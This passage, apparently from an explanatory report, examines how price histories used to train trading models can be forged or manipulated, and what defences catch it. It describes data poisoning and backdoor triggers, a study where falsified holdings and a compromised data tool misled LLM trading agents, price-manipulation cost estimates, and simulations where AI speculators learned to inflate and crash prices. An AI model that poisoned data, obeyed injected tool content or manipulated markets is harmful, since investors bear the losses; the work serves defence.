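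Most of the missing records were lost through clerical error. Thomson used a table to translate each broker's wording into a five-point scale, and clerks sometimes overwrote an old entry when a broker changed its wording. The next time Thomson built the database for its customers, the old recommendations had no translation and dropped out. In September 2001, this removed all 1,716 of one broker's past "market perform" ratings. Thomson restored them 14 months later, apparently without telling subscribers, and found the fault that had removed them only in 2007, after Ljungqvist and colleagues had begun asking questions.

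Thomson made some changes deliberately, because brokers that adopted a new rating scale sometimes asked it to restate their entire rating history on that scale. The brokers weren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone, but the database no longer showed the advice investors had received at the time. An outsider can therefore get a vendor to rewrite old records without breaking into its systems.

The changes affected backtests. Ljungqvist and colleagues simulated a strategy that bought the shares whose average rating had improved most and bet against those whose rating had worsened most. For the years before 2001, the strategy earned about 5 percentage points a year more on the 2003, 2004 and 2005 copies than on the 2002 copy. The extra profit disappeared on a corrected 2007 copy. Other errors made strategies look worse. Shares gained an average of 3.02 percent in the three days around an upgrade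 in the corrected copy, but only 2.30 percent in the 2004 copy.

Thomson said the data errors were inadvertent, and Ljungqvist and colleagues saw little reason for a vendor to falsify its history. But in four of the six comparisons between successive copies of I/B/E/S, more than a tenth of the records had changed, a larger share than the careful forger altered in the earlier example (25 of Calder's 250 closing prices). FINOS warns that the effects of poisoned data may stay hidden until a major failure, and the I/B/E/S fault lasted for years. Closing prices would be harder to forge than I/B/E/S records, because many more firms keep their own copies of them.

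I/B/E/S also stores analysts' forecasts of company earnings. *Analysts' annual earnings forecasts and changes to the I/B/E/S database* compared versions from 2009 and 2015 and found that forecasts for the same years looked more accurate and less biased in the later version. A model trained on that version could learn to give analysts' forecasts more weight than the accuracy of the original forecasts justified.

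Hedge funds have a reason to make their past returns look better, unlike the clerks and Thomson, who did not stand to gain from the errors in I/B/E/S. The funds report their monthly returns to public databases partly to attract investors. *Change You Can Believe In* (Patton, 2016) summarises a study by Patton and two co-authors that compared versions of these databases from 2007 to 2011. Of 12,128 funds, 45 percent had revised at least one past return. About 21 percent had changed a monthly return by at least one percentage point, which is large compared with the average monthly return of 0.62 percent.

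Patton and his co-authors considered innocent explanations for the changes to funds' past returns. Obvious typing errors, such as a wrong sign or swapped digits, accounted for less than 2 percent of the revisions. Funds that hold assets without a clear market price may report an estimate and correct it later, but almost half of the revisions changed returns that were more than a year old. Downward revisions were more common and larger than upward ones, so investors who relied on the first version saw better returns than the revised records showed. Funds that had never revised their returns later outperformed those that had by about 0.3 percentage points a month.

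This does not prove that the funds were dishonest, and Patton accepts that some revisions may be harmless. The figures are also the funds' own reports of their performance, not market prices. No exchange publishes a fund's monthly return, so an outsider who sees only the latest version of a database has nothing to check it against. The study found the revisions by comparing the latest versions with earlier ones.

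The closest evidence on price history comes from the Fama-French factors, which researchers calculate from share prices and company accounts. One of them, the value factor, is the return on shares with low prices relative to the company's book value, minus the return on shares with high ones. In *Noisy Factors*, Akey, Robertson and Simutin (2024) compared the versions of the factors available in June 2005 and June 2006. The value factor's return differed in 98 percent of the months both versions covered, by an average of more than 2 percentage points at an annual rate.

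These changes can affect judgements about investment skill. A fund's alpha is the part of its return that the factors don't explain, and investors often treat it as a sign of the manager's ability. When Akey and colleagues calculated the annual alphas of mutual funds using the 2010 and 2022 versions of the factors, more than half of the estimates changed by over one percentage point. *Noisy Factors in Law* (Robertson, Akey and Simutin, 2025) gives examples in which such changes would decide an expert witness's conclusion.

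To find the cause, Akey and colleagues wrote their own program to calculate the factors and ran it on archived copies of the underlying data, including the CRSP share records. With the method held constant, fewer than 0.25 percent of the alphas changed by more than one percentage point, so most of the differences came from changes in how the factors were calculated rather than in the raw data. This is mildly reassuring about stored share prices, at least for recent decades. Before 1963, however, updates to the raw data explained about half of the variation in the changes. Part of that may come from the daily New York Stock Exchange data that CRSP merged into its records for 1925 to 1962.

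The reassurance doesn't extend to a targeted forgery. A factor averages the returns of many shares, so 25 small edits to Calder's prices would barely affect it but could distort the predictions of a model trained on Calder alone.

Akey and colleagues also report that the investment firm Dimensional Fund Advisors has produced the factors since 2003, a fact first made public in 2023. The firm is known for value investing and has used the value factor's performance in its marketing. For 20 years, most users had no way of knowing that a firm with a commercial interest in the numbers was producing them, though this is not evidence of manipulation.

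### Inside a trading firm

A fund's employee may be able to reach its models and data without going through a vendor. The SEC (2025), the American securities regulator, announced in January that the hedge fund manager Two Sigma had settled charges of failing to deal with known weaknesses in its investment models. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties for this and for breaking a whistleblower protection rule, and had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

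In September 2025, the authorities charged a former Two Sigma researcher, Jian Wu. The civil complaint, summarised in the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu secretly altered at least 14 models so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while presenting them as original. The changes allegedly led Two Sigma to trade in ways it had not intended and cost some clients at least $165 million. Stempel (2025), reporting for Reuters, put Wu's gain at $23.5 million.

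In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu waited until Two Sigma had approved and released a model, then changed its parameters, and that when the firm discovered the scheme, Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment, and there appears to have been no trial or guilty plea since.

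Wu is accused of changing the models, not the prices they learned from, so this was not data poisoning. If the allegations are true, one employee at a sophisticated firm was able to alter stored numbers for 21 months and change what its clients bought and sold. The firm's price history may have been more or less exposed than its models, because a firm may protect its data and its model settings differently.

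Prosecutors do make one allegation about data, that Wu secretly tested models on data sets that misrepresented how the models would perform after release. They do not say the data sets contained false prices. A researcher could get a misleading result from accurate prices by choosing only the years or shares that suited the model.

The case also suggests a motive that most discussions of poisoning leave out. An employee whose bonus depends on how good a model appears could profit from false prices in the years reserved for a backtest, even if the model never made money in live trading. The employee wouldn't need an investment that gains when the model errs.

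Firms also keep records of what they own. Some AI trading programs, called agents, read these records before each decision and use language models to study the market and place trades. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when someone falsifies the records. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks in a simulation of one October, without trading costs.

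In one attack, Yan and colleagues added invented trades to the file that listed an agent's holdings. The trades had genuine market prices and realistic times, so a check on the prices alone would have missed them. For an agent that chose its own steps, the return for the month fell from 7.81 percent to 1.88 percent. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps went from a gain of 0.99 percent to a loss of 0.17 percent. In a separate comparison, this second agent earned 0.91 percent without an attack, so its results may not vary much by chance. The study reports only one unattacked run of the first agent in this set-up. That agent returned 11.59 percent in a different unattacked run, in which it also received genuine news.

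In another test, the researchers changed the holdings that the agents saw but kept an accurate log elsewhere. The first agent always saw that it held none of one stock, so it kept buying. Its return was 9.83 percent, higher than without the attack. The second always saw a positive holding, so it kept selling shares it no longer had. It was in effect making a growing bet against a rising market, and it lost 61 percent. Comparing the holdings the agents saw with the accurate log would have revealed both errors immediately.

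Yan and colleagues did not alter the price history or retrain a model, so these experiments are not evidence about poisoned training data. A further test used false prices, but only in live use. A compromised data tool reported to the first agent that Microsoft had fallen 61 percent and Apple 60 percent in a day. The agent treated the fall as a bargain and spent 78 percent of its cash on the two stocks. A person would probably have suspected an error, but the tool also supplied false social media posts that supported the prices.

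### Free price data

Students, academics and small traders often use free price data, which lacks several of the checks that vendors and their paying customers provide. Kaggle, where Gallagher and colleagues got their Google prices, lets registered users upload datasets. If an uploader makes a mistake or plants a false price, everyone who downloads the file receives it. Errors in a popular file may last for years, because researchers need the same data to compare their results with earlier work.

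Other researchers use free programs that collect prices from Yahoo Finance. False figures could come from the website or the program, since anyone who controls the program's code can change the numbers it saves. The data also depend on what the website contains on the day of the download. The bond-fund dividend missing from Yahoo's data would have given anyone who downloaded that fund's adjusted prices the wrong figures, while someone with an older file might have had the right ones. Even if a researcher has checked one copy of a price history, a later download may therefore contain errors.

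Even a brief error can become permanent in stored records. The Nasdaq test prices appeared after trading had ended, when a program that saves daily closes is likely to run. If the program never downloads that date's price again, the false close stays in its file after the website has corrected it.

Qlib, Microsoft's free toolkit for investment research, can use price files that volunteers assemble and publish. Anyone with permission to release a new version of such a file could change the price history for every user who later downloads it. Users can't easily tell whether a changed price is a correction, a new adjustment for a dividend or a forgery. Many may never look at the prices, because the toolkit turns the files into training examples automatically.

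The direct victims of a poisoned free dataset would mostly be people with little money at stake, since large funds usually pay for data. The false prices could still affect a fund that uses a forecasting model someone else trained on them. A fund that downloads such a model does not receive the price history, so it cannot check those prices against its vendor's data.

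## Creating misleading price history through real trades

An attacker who can't alter any stored copy of a price history can still add misleading prices to it by trading. Suppose someone buys enough Calder Freight shares to raise the day's closing price from $50.00 to $50.25. The exchange, the vendors and the funds all correctly record $50.25, so comparing their copies won't reveal the manipulation. A model trained on the record still learns from a price produced by the attacker's trades rather than by ordinary investors' opinions of Calder.

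Unlike forgery, trading costs money and can't change old prices, so someone who wants to influence a model trained on ten years of data may have to trade for years.

### The price of a false price

People who execute large orders often estimate their effect with a rule of thumb:

price move ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Daily volatility is the standard deviation of the asset's daily returns. If a share has a daily volatility of 2 percent, a 1 percent move requires an order equal to a quarter of a day's volume, because the square root of one quarter is one half. That order is $250 million for a share that trades $1 billion a day, but only $250,000 for an asset that trades $1 million a day.

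The attacker loses only part of the money spent, because the shares are still worth something. The loss comes from buying while the price is rising and selling while it is falling. Under the square-root rule, the average purchase price is above the starting price by about two thirds of the final rise. If the price stays up until the attacker begins to sell, the average sale price is above the starting price by about one third of the rise, so the attacker loses about a third of the rise on each share. If the price has already returned to its starting level, selling pushes it below that level, and the loss is four times as large.

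| Asset | Daily volatility | Daily volume | Move | Amount to buy | Loss on round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large share | 2 percent | $1 billion | 1 percent | $250 million | $0.8 million to $3.3 million |
| Small asset | 2 percent | $1 million | 1 percent | $250,000 | $800 to $3,300 |
| Calder | 1 percent | $40 million | 0.5 percent | $10 million | $17,000 to $67,000 |

These are rough averages that exclude fees. At the 0.35 percent that Zhang and Li charged in their backtest, trading costs would add $875,000 to the round trip in the large share. Luck matters more on any single attempt, because someone who holds $250 million of a share overnight will typically gain or lose about $5 million from ordinary price movements.

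A model needs repetition to learn a pattern, and each repeated trade adds to the trader's expected loss. In the earlier example, the careful forger gave a one-weight model a false momentum weight of about 0.18 by making 25 half-percent edits, chosen partly using the returns on the following two days. A trader has to act before the close and knows only the returns for that day and the day before. If the trader pushed the price by half a percent on the 25 days when those two returns differed most, the false weight would be about 0.12, roughly two standard errors from zero.

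The 25 round trips would lose between $0.4 million and $1.7 million, plus up to $875,000 in trading costs. The model would then forecast a gain above its own trading costs only after Calder rose almost 3 percent. That happens about once every two years, so the attack would not be worth the money.

Many small pushes lose less money than a few large ones for nearly the same effect on the weight. Halving the size of a push cuts the money needed to a quarter and the loss to an eighth, but only roughly halves the effect. Fifty pushes of a quarter of a percent would therefore move the weight almost as far as 25 pushes of half a percent, for a quarter of the loss. Trading costs would fall only by half, so they eventually limit the savings from making pushes smaller.

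Large price moves are much worse value for money. In the earlier backdoor example, the forger planted a 5 percent rise after each trigger. Producing one such rise in Calder by trading would take 25 times the usual daily volume, or $1 billion. The rule is unreliable at that size because researchers have mostly tested it on orders well below a full day's volume, but the purchase would be impractical even if the true figure were a tenth as large. A trader who wants the record to show a sharp rise after the trigger would do better to place the trigger just before a rise that will happen anyway, but this requires knowing in advance that the rise is coming.

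### Wash trading and false volume

The rule covers people who trade with others, but in wash trading the same person is on both sides of the trade, so the shares or coins don't change owners and the only cost is the fee. An exchange that invents trades to look busy pays no fee. Both practices most directly affect volume, which many models use as an input alongside prices.

Cryptocurrency exchanges provide the best evidence of how much fake trading a market record can contain. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 exchanges for statistical signs of fake trades. For example, real traders favour round sizes, and the first digits of real trade sizes follow a well-known pattern in which 1 is the most common. The regulated exchanges showed the expected patterns, but many unregulated ones did not. The paper estimated that, on average, more than 70 percent of the volume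 reported by the unregulated exchanges was fake.

Bitwise Asset Management gave a higher estimate in a 2019 presentation to the SEC, saying that about 95 percent of reported Bitcoin volume was fake or meaningless. Bitwise had an interest in this result because it wanted approval for a Bitcoin fund and was arguing that the genuine market was small, orderly and easy to watch. The SEC rejected the application later that year. The two estimates cover different exchanges and use different methods, and neither rests on records of who owned the accounts. An unusual mix of trade sizes could come from automated trading by honest customers, though that would hardly explain why the regulated exchanges lacked it. The exact share is uncertain, but even the lower estimate means that most of the volume in some price histories was fake.

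False volume also makes real manipulation look more expensive than it is. If an asset reports $1 million of trading a day and 70 percent of that is invented, the genuine volume is $300,000. A 1 percent move then takes about $75,000, rather than the $250,000 suggested by the reported volume.

Invented trades can change prices too. *Price Manipulation in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Gandal, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) analyzes leaked account records from Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange. Suspicious accounts there acquired about 600,000 bitcoins, apparently without paying for them. Bitcoin's price rose by an average of 4 percent on days when these accounts were active and fell slightly on other days. The paper concludes that this activity probably caused the rise from around $150 to more than $1,000 in late 2013. The accounts may have been busiest when demand was already strong, so the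 4 percent could overstate their effect. Any training data that covers Bitcoin's early price history still includes the late 2013 rise.

None of these manipulators is known to have had trading models in mind. Their cases show that a determined trader or a dishonest exchange can leave large, lasting distortions in an accurate price record, but not that anyone could control those distortions precisely enough to make a model learn a particular pattern.

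### Steering models that have finished learning

Researchers have tested precise interference only on models that were already trained. The experiment closest to real trading is in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, by Micah Goldblum and colleagues. The attacker places orders in the order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that have not yet been accepted. The models' input is one minute of the book, condensed into an average of the offered prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. The models predict whether that average will rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later.

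The data came from the first hour of trading in Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares on days in September and October 2019. The models were right 34 to 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Carefully placed orders cut the accuracy of the Ford and General Electric models by 15 to 29 percentage points. On average, the attacker needed enough capital to cover orders worth $10,000 to $35,000. Random orders with a budget of more than $2 million cut accuracy by less than 4 points.

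Those attacks assume that the attacker knows the model, the right answer and the whole minute of trading in advance. Goldblum and colleagues call this entirely unrealistic, so they also computed fixed sequences of orders from past data and replayed them unchanged on new Ford data. The sequences changed 10 to 40 percent of the correct predictions they targeted. The highest figure was for a model that the attacker had not used to prepare the orders. Goldblum and colleagues give no matching figure for random orders in this second test, which would have been a useful comparison because random orders might also easily change the predictions of a model that barely beats guessing.

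The attacker lost less than $1 on average, before fees, because few of the orders led to a trade. For the same reason, the result provides little evidence about poisoning price history. An order that nobody accepts is not recorded in the closing price or the volume, so it would not affect a model trained on daily bars. It would remain in a stored history of the order book, and high-frequency firms do train on such histories, but the experiment did not retrain a model on the altered data. The simulation replayed the original market, so other traders could not react to the false orders. Spoofing, which these orders resemble, is illegal in the United States.

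The attack was less effective on some shares than others, and it barely affected the Nvidia models, which lost 2 to 8 points. Nvidia shares then cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much, so even one extra share was too large a step for fine adjustments.

*Taking Over the Stock Market*, by Elior Nehemya and colleagues, describes an attack that alters price data on its way to the victim without affecting the market itself. The attacker is a dishonest broker or an intruder who intercepts the data between the broker and the trader. Three neural networks used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would be higher or lower five minutes later, and were right about two thirds of the time. The attacker computed one small pattern of changes from 120 past examples and added it to every later input. With the altered inputs, the networks predicted a rise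 more than 92 percent of the time on average across five well-known shares, although prices rose in only half of the test examples.

The changes averaged 0.02 percent of the price, or about 3 cents on a $141 share. By the square-root rule, moving a share with 2 percent daily volatility by that much takes one ten-thousandth of a day's volume, or $100,000 if the share trades $1 billion a day. That may be affordable even if the attacker has to repeat it every minute for 25 minutes. Because the pattern is added to whatever the price is doing, the attacker would not have to cancel out everyone else's trades, as some backdoor triggers would require. But such a share typically moves about 0.1 percent in a minute, five times the intended push, so the attacker could not tell whether each push had worked. The square-root rule also describes the average effect of large orders, not the exact effect of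 small ones. Nehemya and colleagues did not test whether trades could reproduce the pattern.

Pushing a real price also affects later prices, while falsifying data does not. Chen and Zhu (2019) measured how much this matters in *State Attack on Autoregressive Models*, an earlier version of their work on manipulating the environment. They simulated a series in which each value depended on the previous three, and a forecaster whose three weights were nearly correct. The attacker wanted to halve the swings in the forecasts. The attack's score was the squared distance between the forecasts and the attacker's targets, plus a penalty for effort, so lower was better.

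Over 50 runs, an attacker who did nothing scored 133.9 on average, where lower is better. An attacker who planned ahead scored 11.5. An attacker who chose the best push at each step without considering later ones scored 1,492, because each push disturbed later values and required a bigger correction. In a second simulated series, where effects died out sooner, the attacker who planned ahead and the one who didn't scored almost the same.

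The planning attacker knew exactly how the series behaved, and nobody has that knowledge of a share price. Chen and Zhu also penalized each push in proportion to the square of its size. Under the square-root rule, the money an attacker must trade grows with the square of the price move, but the loss grows with its cube, so large corrections would be even more heavily penalized in a market than in the simulation.

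Only one of these experiments, a student project, used daily prices, which most of the Calder examples involve. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) trained a forecasting network called N-HiTS on the adjusted prices of 360 large American companies. The network reads 100 days of prices and forecasts the next 20. Luszczynski's attack changes the slope of the forecast, because a buyer cares more about the trend. Most earlier attacks were meant to make forecasts less accurate or shift them up or down.

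When the attack could change each daily price by up to 2 percent of the share's median price, it doubled the average slope between the first and last forecasts from 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day. A downward version of the attack reduced the slope to almost zero. With a limit of half a percent, the upward attack still raised the slope by 30 percent. The average forecasting error rose only slightly, from $2.15 to $2.26.

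Part of the steeper slope would appear even without a weakness in the model, because any forecaster that follows recent prices will show a steeper trend if someone lowers the early prices by 2 percent and raises the late ones by 2 percent. The reported errors imply an average share price of around $56, at which this tilt alone would account for about a third of the increase in slope. The rest of the increase suggests that the network amplified the changes.

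The attack needed full access to the model and all 300 days of prices before it altered any of them, and a trader has neither. Moving a share with 2 percent volatility by 2 percent requires trading a full day's volume, and the attacker would have to keep adjusting the price for more than a year. Luszczynski altered only the data that the network received after training, so the experiment does not show how training on the altered data would have affected the network.

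### Could small trades set off a crash?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that an attacker could use small trades to crash a whole market. They name the scheme the Black Tuesday Attack, after the crash of 1929, and imagine a government or large company that wants to do damage and doesn't mind losing money. They ran no experiment. The argument goes as follows:

1. The attacker trains a substitute model on public data to forecast a share index, such as the Nasdaq.
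2. The attacker works out which shares are cheap enough to move.
3. Using the substitute, the attacker finds small changes to those shares' prices that make it predict a steep fall in the index.
4. The attacker trades to bring about those changes in the real market.
5. Investment firms' own models, trained on similar data, make the same prediction, and the firms sell.
6. The selling lowers the index, which seems to confirm the prediction and leads to more selling.

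This attack could be cheaper than it appears. In an example from Hofweber and colleagues, the attacker intervenes in ten shares at ten successive times. Suppose each share trades $100 million a day with 2 percent volatility, and each intervention pushes the price by half a percent. One push takes $6.25 million of trading, and all 100 take $625 million if each requires new trades. The expected loss would be between $1 million and $4 million before fees, which is trivial for a government. But nobody knows whether moving ten shares by half a percent would change the forecast for an index of thousands of companies. If each push had to be 2 percent, the loss would be 64 times as large.

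The evidence for the fifth step is weaker. Attacks on one model often work on others because, as Hofweber and colleagues explain, models trained on similar data pick up the same fragile patterns. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, attacks prepared on one network worked on the other two 93 to 95 percent of the time for IBM and Apple. However, the same program prepared the data for all three networks, and Nehemya and colleagues suggest that this shared code explains the result. In the order-book experiment, where the models also shared their inputs, attacks prepared on one model worked on others 12 to 40 percent of the time. Real firms differ in the shares they follow, how they prepare prices and how far ahead they forecast. No published test measures how well attacks carry over between financial models that differ in all these ways.

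A model must also forecast a fall large enough to act on. Good models of share returns make small, uncertain forecasts, and many would rarely or never predict a steep fall from any input that resembles ordinary trading. An attacker could check whether the substitute model ever predicts one, but couldn't check this for the victims' models.

Other traders may undo the attack while it is under way, because their ordinary buying and selling moves prices away from the planned values. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that the attacker revise the plan at each step or try again until an attempt works. They add that, as far as they know, researchers have not properly studied such an attack. Chen and Zhu's simulation gives some support to replanning, but it used a series with one variable and known behaviour.

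After the firms begin to sell, other investors can buy. If the index has a daily volatility of 1 percent, the square-root rule implies that the firms would have to sell 25 times the normal daily volume to push it down by 5 percent by selling alone. A crash therefore depends on buyers withdrawing. They sometimes do, as on 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes during automated selling, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. That day shows that automated selling can feed on itself and that buyers return when they find no bad news behind a fall. Hofweber and colleagues reply that investors might think a fall is justified if they can't see what caused it, but concede that nobody can predict how long the fall would last.

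Their claim that the attack is possible still holds despite these doubts, but "very likely technically feasible" is too strong because the attack depends on a chain of steps, and the two most important ones have not been tested directly.

The scheme targets models that are already trained, but its trades would remain in the price history used to train later ones. A successful attack would add an example of the attacker's pattern followed by a crash, much like a trigger followed by its target. A failed attempt would add the same pattern followed by an ordinary day, so repeated failures could teach retrained models to ignore the pattern. A few examples of either kind among thousands would have little effect.

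### Speculators that learn to exploit trend followers

The attacks described so far require a person to plan them, but research at the Wharton School suggests that trading programs could learn to manipulate prices without anyone telling them to. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes a simulated market with a few well-informed speculators, some investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who have limited means to trade against mispricing.

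The speculators are programs that learn by trial and error. Goldstein (2026), a co-author, explained the basic method in a presentation to the European Central Bank's research forum. Each program keeps a table of the expected profit from each action in each situation, and updates it after every trade. In the new work, the programs also plan ahead by accounting for how a trade today changes the opportunities tomorrow.

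Where trend following was strong, the programs learned to buy aggressively at the same time, which drew in the trend followers and inflated a bubble. They then sold together at the inflated price, and the market fell sharply. They also learned to push prices too low and profit from the recovery. They coordinated without communicating, using rules that made their behaviour depend on earlier price movements. This is harder than ordinary price-fixing because each speculator has an incentive to sell first once the bubble is large, and the others have little means of punishing a defector if no bubble forms.

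Most trading attacks are unattractive because a manipulator who buys and then sells normally loses money on the round trip. Here, the trend followers' purchases hold the price up while the speculators sell, so the trend followers bear the cost of the manipulation.

In standard models of this kind, trend followers react to the latest price change by a fixed rule, however often it loses them money, whereas a trading model learns its rule from price history. The Wharton programs exploit the trend followers' rule without changing it, so the study is about manipulation of investors who follow past prices, not about poisoning. The study's setting doesn't show what would happen to a fund that retrained its model each month. The fund might learn that sharp rises end in crashes and stop buying into them, or it might learn to follow trends from the early part of each bubble and become easier to exploit.

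Informed speculation does not always destabilise prices, even in theory. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) builds a general model that covers the classic case, in which speculators drive prices away from their proper value, and an example in which they steady prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) accordingly presents the new finding as something AI speculators could do. The evidence comes from simulated markets, and nobody has identified such a bubble in real prices.

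The two kinds of attack could still work together. A one-weight model with a positive momentum weight is a trend follower, because it buys after a rise. If someone had forged Calder's history to raise that weight from zero to 0.18, the fund would have become the kind of investor the Wharton programs learned to exploit. The forger would no longer need a secret trigger, because a strong enough rise in the share price would make the fund buy.

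## What data checks, retraining and defences would stop

A forged price can change a trade only if it passes the fund's data checks and backtest, then stays in the training data for as long as the attacker needs it. A few researchers have also built defences specifically for poisoned forecasting models. If someone moves a price by real trading, the record is accurate and passes most data checks, but the later obstacles still apply.

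### Filters that look for impossible prices

Vendors and funds use cleaning rules to catch typing errors and missed splits in price data. One common rule flags any return more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the average. Calder Freight's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent, so a filter set at five standard deviations flags moves of more than 5 percent. Raising one closing price by 2 percent raises that day's return by about 2 points and lowers the next day's by about 2 points. The filter therefore flags the edit only if the share really rose more than 3 percent on the first day or fell more than 3 percent on the second. If returns follow a bell curve, that happens about once in 370 edits.

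A limit of three standard deviations would catch about 29 percent of these edits. It would also flag about 2,000 genuine returns a year in a fund that follows 3,000 shares, and more in practice because extreme days are more common in real markets than under a bell curve. A test for jumps that reverse the next day works better. It catches somewhat under half of the 2 percent edits, with a similar number of false alarms. This test would not help against the careful forger described earlier, who made 25 half-percent edits to a 250-day record, because those edits make natural reversals smaller.

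Comparing each close with the day's high and low catches large edits more reliably than small ones. If a share's price follows a random walk during the day, the high is at least 2 percent above the close on only about one day in 22. Raising the close by 2 percent would therefore usually put it above the recorded high, but raising it by half a percent would keep it within the day's range on about six days in ten. A forger who can change the close can probably change the high too.

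### Comparing vendors

All these filters have to distinguish forged prices from ordinary market movement. Comparing two vendors' data avoids that problem, because both should report the same closing price however much the share moved. If one vendor lists Calder at $50.25 and another at $50.00, the half-percent difference is obvious. The comparison would expose all 25 of the careful forger's edits, provided the second vendor's copy is genuine.

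If the fund compares adjusted prices from different vendors, it can mistake a difference in method for tampering. After Calder's split and dividend, a vendor that adjusts only for splits shows the March close as $25.00, while one that adjusts for both shows $24.50. That 2 percent difference is as large as the forgery the fund is looking for. The fund can avoid the problem by comparing unadjusted prices. Comparing returns also works, except across dividend dates, where the two methods give different results.

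Suppose two vendors' unadjusted closing prices differ for innocent reasons in one case out of 10,000. Ten years of prices for 3,000 shares contain 7.5 million closes, so the fund would find about 750 disagreements. A small team could check all of them against a third source, and 25 forged prices would add little to the work. The fund should check the file it will train on, because checking the main database would miss an edit made only to a researcher's copy.

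Two vendors are not always independent. If both take prices from the same feed, an error in that feed reaches both. A vendor may also resell another firm's historical price data.

### Saved copies and signed records

A fund can compare a vendor's price history with earlier copies of the same history, as well as with another vendor's. Researchers found the rewritten analyst recommendations and hedge fund returns by comparing old downloads with newer ones. A fund that saves each price as the vendor first published it can list every later change and ask the vendor to explain it.

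Dividend adjustments make this harder, because a forger could hide a few edits among thousands of legitimate changes. The simplest solution is to store unadjusted prices and adjustment factors separately. If the fund has only adjusted prices, it can divide each new value by the old one. After Calder's dividend, the ratio should be 0.98 for every earlier date, apart from rounding. A close that someone had also raised by half a percent would give 0.985.

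Checksums make it quicker to find out whether a file has changed. A checksum is a short code that a program computes from the file's contents, and with a modern method even one altered digit produces a different code. The fund has to keep the code somewhere the forger can't reach, because anyone who can replace both the file and its checksum can make them match. A vendor can also sign each release with a secret key. Customers can then use a public key to confirm that the file came from the vendor and hasn't been altered since.

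Neither method shows that the original prices were true. A dishonest employee with access to the vendor's signing system could release a false history with a valid signature, and so could an honest employee who acted on a false correction notice. These records are most useful against changes made after the vendor releases the data, such as edits to a fund's database or a research file. *TimeGuard* recommends combining defences for forecasting models with records of where the data came from.

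### When a backtest fails and when it agrees

If nobody notices the edits, the fund trains its model and tests it on later data. Suppose the careful forger altered only the training year and gave Calder's one-weight model a false momentum weight of 0.18. In an unaltered test year with no real pattern, the model would beat a constant forecast of zero only about one time in 13. The fund would probably reject the model, and the false prices would then do no harm. It might never suspect forgery, because builders often find patterns that disappear in new data.

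Simulated profit would be a less reliable check. At a trading cost of 0.35 percent, the model would buy only after a rise of about 1.9 percent, which would happen six or seven times in the year. With so few trades, it would make money by luck in nearly one year in five. A fund that looked only at profit would therefore accept the model more often than one that also measured its forecasting errors.

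The backtest gives the wrong answer if the forger has altered the test year in the same way. The recorded returns would then show a day-to-day correlation of about 0.18, almost three standard errors from zero, and the fund would take this as confirmation. The correlation might still look suspiciously high, because Zhang and Li's best model averaged only 0.057 on a different task. A builder who gets three times that from a single weight ought to check the data.

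A fund could protect the backtest by taking the test prices from a different vendor. It could also run the finished model without trading and compare its forecasts with prices recorded after the forger's edits. The true correlation would be zero, and distinguishing it from a false correlation of 0.18 at the usual threshold of two standard errors would take about 125 trading days. For a false correlation of 0.05, it would take about 1,600 trading days, or more than six years.

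None of these tests would find a backdoor unless the trigger happened to occur in the test period.

### How long an edit lasts

Retraining removes false prices if the training window drops old data. With a 250-day window, each edit drops out after about 250 trading days, although the fund may keep using the affected model until the next retraining. If the forger spread the 25 edits evenly over the year, the false weight would fall gradually, to about half its original size after six months. To keep it at its original size, the forger would have to keep making about 25 edits a year.

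Retraining on a growing window keeps the edits in the training data, and new data only dilutes them. If the later years are unedited and contain no real pattern, the false weight of 0.18 falls to about 0.08 after a second year of data, 0.03 after five years in total and 0.015 after ten. A short rolling window drops the edits sooner, but it is easier to poison because each edit is a larger share of the data.

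If the fund downloads a fresh price history for retraining every month, the next download removes any edits the forger made to a research copy. It doesn't remove edits made to the vendor's history, because every download includes them.

Some firms save time by updating an existing model with new data instead of starting again, which could leave a backdoor in place after the poisoned prices have gone. *TimeGuard* reports tests on California traffic data in which three models were poisoned with BackTime and then trained further on a small set of clean examples. The average error against the attacker's target pattern rose only from 14.2 to 18.2, so the models still followed the trigger closely. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), updating only the last layer of poisoned models on clean data reduced the attack's success rate from 80 to 55 percent. Neither test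 imitated years of monthly updates, which might weaken a backdoor more.

### Why weak patterns help and hinder the forger

The forecasts of Zhang and Li's best model have a correlation of 0.057 with what they predict, so they account for only about 0.3 percent of its variation. In Calder's 250-day record, a forger could create a false weight of 0.057 with about six well-chosen edits of half a percent each.

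The fund would be unlikely to notice, because chance alone produces a weight at least that far from zero in about one year in three. Someone forging an old record doesn't depend on luck, because they can calculate the weight the unaltered record would give and make exactly the edits needed to change it.

Noise protects the fund more effectively at the next stage. With a weight of 0.057, the forecast exceeds the 0.35 percent trading cost only after a rise of more than 6 percent, which would almost never happen at Calder's volatility. Many builders also shrink uncertain weights towards zero. This shrinks false weights as well as real ones, so the forger is less likely to cause a trade, but the error remains in the model.

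Training one model on many shares is a stronger protection. A year of data for 3,000 shares contains 750,000 returns, so 25 edits to Calder's data would change a weight shared by all the shares by less than 0.0001. Creating a false weight of 0.057 would take about 18,000 edits across the 3,000 shares. A more flexible model might still learn a separate pattern for Calder if its inputs distinguish the company, for example by size or industry.

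### Trimming the worst-fitting examples

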